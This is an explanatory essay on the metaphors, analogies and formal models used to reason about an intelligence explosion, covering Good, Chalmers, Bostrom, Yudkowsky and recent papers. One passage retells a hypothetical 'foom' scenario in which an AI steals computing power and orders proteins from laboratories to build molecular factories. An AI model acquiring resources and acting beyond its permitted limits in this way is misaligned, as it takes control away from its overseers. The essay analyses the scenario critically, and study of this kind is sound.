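# Metaphor, Analogy and Formal Models in Reasoning about an Intelligence Explosion

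## Intelligence explosions and the ways people reason about them

An intelligence explosion is a rapid escalation of AI capability in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build better ones still. It is a hypothesis about the future, and researchers disagree about whether one will happen, how fast it would go and what would stop it. The idea is more than sixty years old, and for most of that time it had little to do with any working machine. But AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

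### Good's argument

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

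By definition, a machine that beats people at everything intellectual must also beat them at machine design. But the definition doesn't specify how much better the next machine would be, or how long it would take to build. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper mostly by economists, object to "unquestionably" for this reason, arguing that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some part of the process becomes a bottleneck.

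Good answered two objections of his day. The engineer B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good granted that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that one built at double the cost would be ultraintelligent. This is a guess about costs that does not follow from his deduction. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

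Good (1962) gives an earlier, more everyday version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, starting from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that spending many times as much would probably produce a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and that a small percentage more would produce one with that of the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and he expected an "explosive" development in science at that point, by which he meant far faster than any science had developed before. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it had none.

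### The loop

Good's 1965 passage describes one machine designing better ones. An explosion needs this step to repeat. Ord (2026) makes the repetition explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where a first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, has also described the explosion in economic language. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he uses "cognitive reinvestment" to mean spending intelligence on producing more intelligence.

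In its present-day form, the loop can begin before any system is ultraintelligent. AI systems take over some of the work of a company's researchers, such as writing code and running experiments, which gives the company more research labour than its staff alone provide. The company uses the extra labour to find better training methods, better data or more efficient code, and trains its next system with them. That system then helps develop the one after. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a better program can be used in research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

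People disagree about how much of this to call "recursive self-improvement". Ord uses the term very broadly. It covers an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, whether people do nearly all of the work or none, and even if the gains fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues complain that a few even broader definitions include any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which means almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. At the narrow end, they note, Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

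*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of the technical literature, adds a different kind of condition, that the mechanism producing the improvements must itself improve. If a company retrains a coding agent every month by a fixed procedure, the agent may get steadily better at coding without getting any better at improving coding agents. The distinction matters because gains compound only when they improve the part of the system that produces further gains. Still, Ord's broad definition is more convenient because it leaves open whether progress accelerates. Recursive self-improvement will therefore mean any process in which AI contributes to building its successors, whether or not people are still involved and whether or not progress speeds up.

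### What counts as an explosion

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) usefully distinguishes three terms: the "singularity" is the hypothetical end state, the intelligence explosion is the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement is the mechanism that drives it. Authors still differ about what has to grow in an intelligence explosion. For Good in 1962 it was science, and for Ord and Chan and colleagues it is the capability of AI systems. For MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, it is technology at large. They expect that once AI can do much of the work of human researchers, ten years will bring roughly a hundred years of advances, even without a software feedback loop.

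Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ more sharply about speed. The philosopher David Chalmers opens *The Singularity* (2010) by describing each generation of machines creating more intelligent ones, without specifying a pace. Good required only a pace unprecedented in any science. Ord writes of "rapidly escalating AI capabilities", and Chan and colleagues of advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Definitions also differ about what starts the process. Good's trigger was a machine of a certain intelligence, whereas *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) dates the onset of self-amplifying improvement from the moment the loop crosses a stability threshold, whatever the system's level of intelligence.

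Because of these differences, two people could agree on every event of the next ten years and still disagree about whether an explosion had taken place. Ord describes a case in which AI makes AI research run ten times faster than people alone could manage, and the speed-up then stays at ten. This is an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, because two years' worth of progress takes less than three months, but not under Cunningham and colleagues', because capability never comes near infinity. Ord says the case would bring many of the dangers of an explosion anyway.

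From here on, "intelligence explosion" has the wide sense given at the start, a rapid escalation that AI systems drive by helping to build better AI systems, whether or not it runs to infinity. The strict sense is too narrow. Ord shows that if every trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, capability can outgrow every exponential curve without ever reaching infinity, and it would be odd not to call such growth an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues themselves base their analysis on a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, which elasticity, introduced below, makes precise. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario falls outside the wide sense in cases where no AI helps to build its successor, however much it might change the world.

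### Kinds of growth

The strict definition distinguishes very fast growth from growth that reaches infinity. Four invented quantities, all starting at 1, illustrate the difference.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 1 every year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential | double every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Super-exponential, not singular | multiply by 2, then 4, then 8, then 16 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
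| Singular | each doubling takes half as long as the last | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, and exponential growth adds the same percentage. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rises without limit, so the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. Singular growth is an extreme form of super-exponential growth in which the quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date.

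The singular row follows an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. Suppose that AI researchers, running on computers, work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, so in the model infinitely many doublings have happened by the end of year 4.

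The early values in the singular row are misleading. After three years the quantity has only just caught up with linear growth and is half the exponential figure, so anyone who ranked the four quantities on three years of data would have put it joint last. Four days before the end of year 4, it is still at about 365.

Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity this way. People who use such a model think it may fit part of the real path better than an equally simple alternative, but that some limit missing from the equations will make it fail before the date when it predicts infinity. Exponential models eventually fail for the same reason. A population that grows exponentially for a while runs short of room, and its growth curve flattens into an S.

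Whether growth is called linear or exponential also depends on the scale of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But because Elo is logarithmic, the odds that a program beats an opponent of fixed strength have risen exponentially over the same years. Nothing about the programs determines which description is right. Ord finds that singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale, since if a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm.

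Elasticity, a common term in this literature, is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. Suppose a canteen with 200 cooks serves 10,000 meals a day. If it hires two more cooks (1%) and then serves 50 more meals a day (0.5%), the elasticity of meals with respect to cooks is 0.5. It is below 1 because the cooks share the same ovens.

For an intelligence explosion, the output is the pace of improvement and the input is the level the technology has already reached. Cunningham and colleagues put the dividing line at an elasticity of 1. If a one percent rise in the level raises the pace by more than one percent, with human labour and computing power held fixed, the growth rate climbs as the technology improves, which is self-sustaining acceleration. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 the growth rate declines without outside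 help. The elasticity can change along the way, so acceleration may last for a time and then stop.

### Why the reasoning is indirect

No intelligence explosion has happened yet, so there is no past case to measure and compare with a future one. The feedback loop is partly running, since AI already does some AI research. Chan and colleagues judge that the resulting productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and they know of no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as training runs that last for months, would hold back progress. Much of the relevant data exists only inside AI companies.

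Better data alone would not close the gap. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* states that current evaluations measure components of the loop but do not yet identify how an improvement in an AI system's research ability causally affects the productivity of subsequent development. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out singular growth unless one assumes a particular form of equation, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth now. Applying the observations of 2026 to systems that do not yet exist therefore requires a further argument.

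Good's 1965 paper already uses several kinds of argument. Its phrase "intelligence explosion" is a metaphor, its central passage is a deduction, its sketch of the machine relies on an analogy with the human brain, and its conclusions include a prediction with a date. People now use much the same tools, with some additions.

People use a metaphor, which describes one thing in the words of another, to make an unfamiliar process easy to picture, as with "explosion". They use a conceptual argument, such as Good's, to show that a conclusion follows from a definition and a few premises, before anyone has measured a growth rate. They use an analogy to learn about an unknown case from a known one. Ord, for example, borrows the idea of a "generation time", the time that one trip round a loop takes, from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Others choose a reference class,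 a set of past cases to which they assign the new one, and base their prediction on its record. If AI research belongs with computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, the record is that keeping up the same rate of progress took ever more researchers. Modellers write equations for growth to derive exactly what would happen if their assumptions held. Forecasters give a date or a number that people can later check against events. Chan and colleagues, for example, tentatively extrapolate to the automation of months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

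## Metaphor: what "explosion", "takeoff" and "singularity" suggest

In *Models and Metaphors* (1962), the philosopher Max Black argued for an "interaction" view, on which a good metaphor leads the reader to apply a system of beliefs about one subject to another. The reader then notices the features of the second subject that fit those beliefs and overlooks those that don't. Older theories had treated a metaphor as a substitute for a literal statement, or as a comparison with "like" left out, which implied that a writer could always replace it with literal language.

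Black (1977), in *More about metaphor*, concludes that "every metaphor is the tip of a submerged model". He works through the sentence "Marriage is a zero-sum game". A zero-sum game is a contest between two opponents in which one can win only at the other's expense. Applied to marriage, the metaphor implies a sustained struggle in which whatever one partner gains, in power, money or satisfaction, the other loses. The sentence states none of this, but anyone who takes the metaphor seriously has to consider it. The metaphor leaves out what a couple gain together. It also fits marriage only loosely, since marital struggles rarely end in a clear victory and "winning" has to be given a broader meaning.

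The interaction happens in the minds of speaker and hearer, so two competent readers can understand the same metaphor in different, even conflicting, ways. Black also called a metaphor dormant if people no longer notice it but would benefit from noticing it again. He imagined a bright child who hears a scientist speak of a "field of force" and asks who ploughs it. "Intelligence explosion" is probably dormant for researchers who write it every day and active for a newspaper reader who sees it for the first time.

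### Explosion

When Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, people already used "population explosion" to mean only fast growth that feeds on itself. The phrase suits his argument well in that weak sense, but a reader who thinks of a bomb or a gas leak will expect much more than this kind of growth.

| What people know about explosions | Counterpart in AI | Does Good's argument support it? |
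|---|---|---|
| Each reaction sets off others | Each system helps build a better one | Yes, this is its core |
| Nothing much happens before the spark | A threshold of capability | In part: his machine must design better than people can, but weaker systems already help with research |
| It is over in an instant | Progress too fast for people to respond | No, he gives no time for a step |
| It starts at one point | One machine or one company | No, many machines in many places would do as well |
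| It wrecks whatever is near | Catastrophe | No, harm depends on what the machines do |
| It stops when the fuel runs out | Limits on computing power, data or ideas | No, he names no limit |

Of the things "explosion" suggests, speed is the one readers most easily mistake for part of the argument. But machines can help improve machines for decades without a sudden leap in progress. *When Machines Improve Machines* repeats an example from the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam about the chip maker Intel. Faster chips gave Intel's engineers more powerful computers, which they used to run better simulations and design the next chips. The result was continued growth and "hardly an abrupt intelligence explosion". Liu and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems that modify themselves. Even if researchers show that a system has become better at making improvements over a few generations,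 it doesn't follow that progress will keep accelerating.

The threshold implied by "explosion" is also disputed. Commenting in 2026 on Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI leads, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expected no "phase change" even as the share approaches 100%. He cites programming as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. He expects people to remain the bottleneck because they do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. Narayanan presents this as a default expectation and grants that the precedent doesn't guarantee it.

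As for destruction, Yudkowsky, who has done more than most to warn about the danger, remarks that even a very fast explosion is "not necessarily a bad thing, nor inevitably a good one". The outcome depends on the system's goals. The last row of the table gets the least attention. Real explosions are brief because they use up their fuel, so a sceptic could fairly use Good's word to argue that a burst of AI progress would soon end. Hardly anyone reads the word that way. In Black's terms, people suppress this feature of explosions when they select the blast.

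The word "intelligence" also brings an assumption, that a single thing called intelligence is growing. Ord points out that several recent economic models instead track how efficiently AI uses computing power. In such a model, the same computers run ever more AI workers, and the workers don't have to become cleverer. Ord thinks "labour explosion" would be a more precise name. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also write of a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion". The same word then covers both rewriting a program, which may take days, and building factories, which takes years.

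### Takeoff

"Takeoff" comes from aviation, and economists borrowed it before AI researchers did. In the 1950s W. W. Rostow described a country's "take-off" into self-sustained growth, a transition he expected to last two or three decades. Writers on AI usually call a takeoff "slow" or "fast", or "soft" or "hard". This is an advantage over "explosion", because people can argue that a takeoff will be slow without contradicting themselves.

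The adjectives "slow" and "fast" have also caused confusion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries and "fast" for one that lasts minutes, hours or days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts a "slow" takeoff in a different sense. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and that Christiano expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. A reader who hears "slow takeoff" is unlikely to picture a four-year doubling, which requires growth of about 19% a year, against under 3% now.

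The word "takeoff" can suggest either smooth acceleration or a sudden change, because an aeroplane gathers speed smoothly along the runway but leaves the ground at a particular moment. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to separate fast progress from discontinuous progress, which people often treat as the same claim. An AI system could become vastly more capable within a year without a jump at any point. Whether there is a jump matters to anyone who hopes for a warning from systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones.

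The takeoff metaphor also implies a beginning and an end. Cotra (2026) writes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that the classic measure of takeoff speed is the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work a person can, and superintelligence far exceeds people. Cotra calls both terms "very slippery". Two forecasters who give the same number of years may therefore have different start and end points in mind.

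### Foom

"Foom" imitates the sound of something catching fire all at once. It became common in the field after Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of an intelligence explosion on a blog in 2008. It evokes the most definite picture of any term in the field but explains the least about how an intelligence explosion would happen.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper uses "AI-go-FOOM" as a colloquial name for a scenario in which one AI system begins to get sustainable returns from improving itself. It rewrites its software, or buys or steals far more computing power. It then works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of them within 72 hours. It uses those proteins to build molecular factories, and the factories to build much faster processors. The scenario starts in one place, unfolds over days and ends with new physical technology.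 None of these details follows from the premise that machines can help design better machines, and Yudkowsky warns that concrete stories like this add "large numbers of auxiliary assumptions".

The idea that an intelligence explosion starts in a single place goes back to another metaphor, the seed. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* traces recursive self-improvement to Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007 on "seed AI", a system that gets better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. The metaphor suggests something small that already contains the plan of the whole plant. This assumption persists in *Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement*, which argues that a new kind of AI that does not learn by imitating people might go from "relevant at all" to superintelligence with between zero and 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027*, in which automated research inside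 a large company leads to superintelligence, puts the corresponding effort at millions of person-years.

The small estimate depends largely on a claim that intelligence has a fairly simple core. A commenter on the essay objects that the core of today's language models is also simple enough for a 30-page guide, yet they took many years of research. This is a good objection, because a short description of a finished invention is poor evidence that inventing it took little work. It challenges the premise rather than the image of AI going "foom", and people who argue over that image can easily miss the premise.

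In everyday use, people often don't distinguish between these words. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) is a sceptical guest post on the blog of the economics writer Noah Smith. Smith's introduction describes a widespread belief in a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM" that would create a technological Singularity. His description combines a speed ("fast takeoff"), a noise ("FOOM") and an end state (the Singularity), as though believing in one meant believing in all three.

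### Singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value, such as the date at which singular growth reaches infinity. Physicists use the word for places where their equations give infinite results, such as the centre of a black hole. They commonly take such a result as a sign that the theory fails there and that some effect it leaves out has taken over. Ord reads the infinities in growth models the same way.

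The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave "singularity" its best-known sense. In 1983 he compared the arrival of minds greater than ours to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, which no one can see into. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes a point at which people must discard their old models because greater intellects will be shaping events. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that in most of Vinge's stories AI crosses a threshold of capability and becomes godlike almost at once.

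Vinge's sense of "singularity" and the mathematical sense are independent. An equation that goes to infinity in 2040 can still be used to predict 2039. And if machines became wiser than people over two centuries, with no curve approaching infinity, people might still be unable to foresee what the machines would do. Inferring "nobody can know what comes afterwards" from "the model has a singularity" therefore confuses the two senses.

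Yudkowsky complains that "Singularity" is also used to mean any great speed-up of the economy. He cites Hanson's model of a world that can copy human minds onto computers. The economy there doubles every few months because workers are cheap to copy, but nobody is smarter than the smartest people today, and the model doesn't require any mind to design a better one. Ord notices an "almost mystical undertone" in futurists' use of the word. The capital letter and the definite article add to it by making "the Singularity" sound like a single event that will happen on a particular date.

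### Fizzle and combustion

In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed two terms for cases in which no explosion happens, "intelligence fizzle" and "intelligence combustion". Which one applies depends on k, the return on reinvested intelligence, a symbol he takes from the physics of the first atomic pile. If k is below 1, each round of improvement brings less than the one before, and the result is a fizzle. If k is slightly above 1, the result is a combustion, and if it is far above 1, with quick returns, the result is an "intelligence explosion".

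He argues for the fizzle on the grounds that many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself then gains only the logarithm of w. With natural logarithms, a million units of work produce a gain of about 13.8. Putting those 13.8 units back into the work raises the gain by about 0.00001, so the process has effectively stopped. In the accompanying scenario, millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only logarithmically more than one copy, and life goes on much as before for centuries.

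Other writers use "fizzle" for a process that starts well and then stalls. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI research that needs both thinking and computing power for experiments. If extra thinking is of little use without extra experiments, self-improvement "will fizzle" once the computers are fully occupied, however many AI researchers there are. A company could in principle overcome this shortage by buying more computers, but that would not remove the limit Yudkowsky describes, which comes from the nature of the problems.

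Neither argument supports the common impression that a fizzle leaves nothing behind. If every unit of improvement leads to a further 0.9 units, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The process dies away, but the total gain is ten times the original one. Bomb designers' usage is a better guide, because they call a weapon a fizzle when its chain reaction ends too early, even though it can still cause a large blast.

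Yudkowsky uses "combustion" for a scenario in which AI workers gradually take over the world's intellectual labour. The word suggests something controlled, like a fire in a boiler, but few readers would have objected if he had called the scenario an explosion. He thought people would have "some chance to react", but he also cites Hanson's prediction that the economy would come to double every month to every year. Even doubling once a year would be 25 times as fast as today.

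### Uses and dangers

These words are still useful, because people need some way to refer to a possibility before they can investigate it, and a metaphor lets them do so without first agreeing on a theory. Yudkowsky compares this to early scientists asking why fire is hot. It was wiser for them to point at the bright, hot stuff coming out of the sticks than to define fire as "the release of phlogiston". Phlogiston later turned out not to exist, so that definition would have built a wrong answer into the question.

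A metaphor can also suggest what to look for. People who think about explosions ask about fuel, the conditions under which a reaction sustains itself, and the time between one reaction and the next. All of these have counterparts in AI development that researchers can try to measure, and Ord's work on generation time grew out of such a question. Once researchers know what to measure, they can drop the metaphor. The word "explosion" probably also helped keep Good's paragraph in circulation for sixty years, which a name like "compounding returns to machine design" would probably not have done.

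The same memorability can make a claim feel better supported than it is. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk meant to deflate the whole idea, begins in 1945 with physicists asking whether an atomic test could set fire to the atmosphere. The speaker compares that worry to throwing a match into dry leaves, then turns to the risk of a "runaway reaction" in AI. So even a sceptical audience pictured the sky on fire before hearing any of the premises. The talk does mention the crucial difference: the physicists could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody has comparable laws for intelligence.

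A vivid metaphor can also mislead people who reject it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that each of the main claims about imminent superintelligence combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. Someone who finds the idea of an explosion absurd may reject the direction too, although the evidence that AI is taking over research work does not depend on how fast the consequences arrive.

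### Do metaphors change people's judgement?

*Metaphors We Think With* (Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, 2011) reports the best-known experiments on metaphor. People read a short report about rising crime in an invented city and said what the city should do. Both versions of the report gave the same statistics, but one described crime as a beast ravaging the city and the other as a virus. In one of the experiments, 71% of those who read about a beast favoured enforcement, such as more police and prisons, compared with 54% of those who read about a virus. When the researchers asked what had influenced them, most people pointed to the statistics. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report, which suggests that the metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what follows.

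Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version of the report without the metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked for people's preferences before they read it. They found no effect of the metaphor, but reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they read. The original design had no neutral version and no measurement beforehand, so it could not separate the effect of the metaphor from the effect of reading about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted in the meantime, and reported new experiments in which the metaphors still had some influence.

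A single word, then, may change some people's answers under some conditions, and the 17-point gap of 2011 is probably near the top of the range. That number is not a reliable estimate for AI, because most people already have opinions about police and prisons but have thought far less about recursive self-improvement. A metaphor might therefore affect them more, though a technical reader may hardly notice it. Myra Cheng and colleagues' *From tools to thieves* (2025) is closer to the subject and draws on over 12,000 metaphors for AI, collected from Americans during one year. The metaphors people chose helped to predict whether they trusted AI and were willing to use it. But this was a survey, and people who already distrust AI may pick darker metaphors.

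### When a word steers policy

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviews the role of metaphor in AI policy in *AI is Like…* (2023), which lists 55 analogies for AI and some of what each implies for regulation. He finds that metaphors influence five stages: how engineers develop a technology, how academics study its effects, what reaches the regulatory agenda, how policymakers debate it, and how legislatures and courts respond. He also describes disputes over internet law in which the choice of analogy materially affected the rules. Unlike the experiments, these disputes involved real decisions, but nobody can rerun a court case with a different metaphor to see whether the outcome changes.

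The metaphor people use for an intelligence explosion might influence which policies they favour. If they picture a blast, the natural policy is to ban work or halt it at some threshold before ignition, since nothing can help afterwards. If they picture a vehicle gathering speed, a speed limit comes to mind. Ord lists both kinds of restriction: enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and limits on how much capability may rise per month. Which is better depends on whether the process has a threshold, and the choice of noun is no evidence about that. The picture of a blast also suggests a deadline. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported a warning from Chan and colleagues, who urged governments to act. The warning may well be right, but the case for urgency has to come from estimates of the feedback loop.

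The phrase "intelligence explosion" may attract investors even if it frightens regulators, because it suggests growth. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom and adds that "boom" is the key word. The article appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion.

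Smith writes that nearly every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco and on technology blogs is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow or pause AI development to prevent an explosion. Smith is "increasingly skeptical" that people should be having this discussion. That skepticism has considerable merit, because a system capable enough to help someone make a weapon is dangerous whether it came from recursive self-improvement or from ten years of ordinary engineering. If governments treat the explosion as the danger, they may relax whenever the evidence for one looks weak.

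Cotra had argued nine months earlier that most of the disagreement about risk stems from different views about speed. Cotra suspects that many people who are not especially worried also expect AGI within a few years, but think it will then take a long time to transform the world. Ord explains why the pace matters even if progress never crosses a threshold or becomes infinite. Faster AI progress leaves less time for safety research, for deliberation inside companies and for society to understand what is happening. It also makes the jumps between models bigger, which removes the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. And it gives a company that is a few months ahead of its rivals a much larger lead in capability.

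Smith's doubt is a sound criticism of the yes-or-no question, but a much weaker reason to stop asking about speed. Cotra proposes a question that avoids the metaphor. If AI in 2028 could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, would those fields make in each calendar year? People who answer "two" and "fifty" know what they disagree about, and later events could show whose answer was closer.

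## The conceptual argument and its premises

In 2010, Chalmers rewrote Good's passage as an argument with explicit premises, so that readers could check whether the conclusion follows and whether the premises are true. They can't do this with the word "explosion" alone. He reasoned that once a speculative thesis has explicit premises, people who reject it have to say which one they deny, and everyone can see what the denial commits them to.

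### Three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then needs three premises:

- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

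It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is far slower than the word "explosion" suggests. He also adds the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of energy or a decision not to go ahead. The condition doesn't make the argument trivially true, because the argument still fails if a machine lacks the ability to design a better one.

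Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is close enough to reproduce its behaviour. If the brain is a machine and people will one day be able to simulate it, they will be able to build AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight ought to manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence had evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone asking how easily it evolves would be living on that planet, so its evolution on Earth is poor evidence that the task is easy. Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries.

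Extension depends on what Chalmers calls an "extendible method", a way of producing AI that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Not every method is extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to produce a genius. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Anyone who denies the premise must hold that human intelligence happens to lie at a limit, either of intelligence itself or of people's ability to build it. Chalmers finds that unlikely, though not impossible.

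### The proportionality thesis

Amplification is much harder to defend. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis: at least among systems of some suitable kind, a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the intelligence of the systems one can design. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can design another 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th machine would be over 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

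Now suppose that the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Intelligence then never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. In both cases every machine designs a better one, which is all that Good's reasoning could show, but the outcome depends on the size of the gains. If 100 steps are enough to reach AI++, though, Chalmers only needs the thesis to hold for those 100 steps.

His evidence for it is thin. He compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance, and suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability produced this large difference in results. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent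 than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer, so the example is about design ability rather than intelligence. Both objections are right, so the example shows at best that something like the thesis held once.

Chalmers can make his argument without the word "intelligence", which helps him answer Thorstad's second point and critics who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. He needs only some capacity G, perhaps programming ability, whose increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with more of G. He also needs a second capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science, and that rises when G rises far enough. An explosion in G would then bring about an explosion in H.

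In this version, an explosion could fail to happen in three ways. There may be no capacity that amplifies itself. There may be one that grows without improving anything else important, as when machines become much better at programming but no better at settling wars. Or people may be able to start the process but not do so. Chalmers thought the third was the most likely. In particular, he thought people or machines might decide not to build successors.

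### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) replaces the chain of machines with a rate:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. The rate at which intelligence increases is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance.

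The ratio separates two questions that people often argue about as one, namely how much AI will multiply the research effort and how much harder the remaining problems will be. People who expect a large multiplication and people who expect harder problems can both be right, in which case they need to compare the two effects. The ratio also shows which assumptions lead to each kind of growth. Suppose an AI system does its own design work, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to intelligence, and growth is exponential. Bostrom gets singular growth by also assuming that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. The rate is then proportional to the square of intelligence, and in his example intelligence goes to infinity after 18 months.

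Bostrom's claim that recalcitrance falls rests on the supposition that constant effort has doubled a system's capability every 18 months, roughly as in Moore's law combined with better software. Each doubling would then add twice as many units of capability as the one before for the same effort, so the effort per unit would halve. Thorstad replies that the effort did not stay constant. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance rose.

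Whether recalcitrance rose depends on the unit of improvement. If the number of transistors doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, a two-million-fold increase. The effort per doubling rose 18-fold, but the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000 because later doublings added far more transistors. Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit, so if intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, the record comes fairly close to his assumption even after Thorstad's correction. If each doubling of the hardware adds only one unit of intelligence, the record supports Thorstad.

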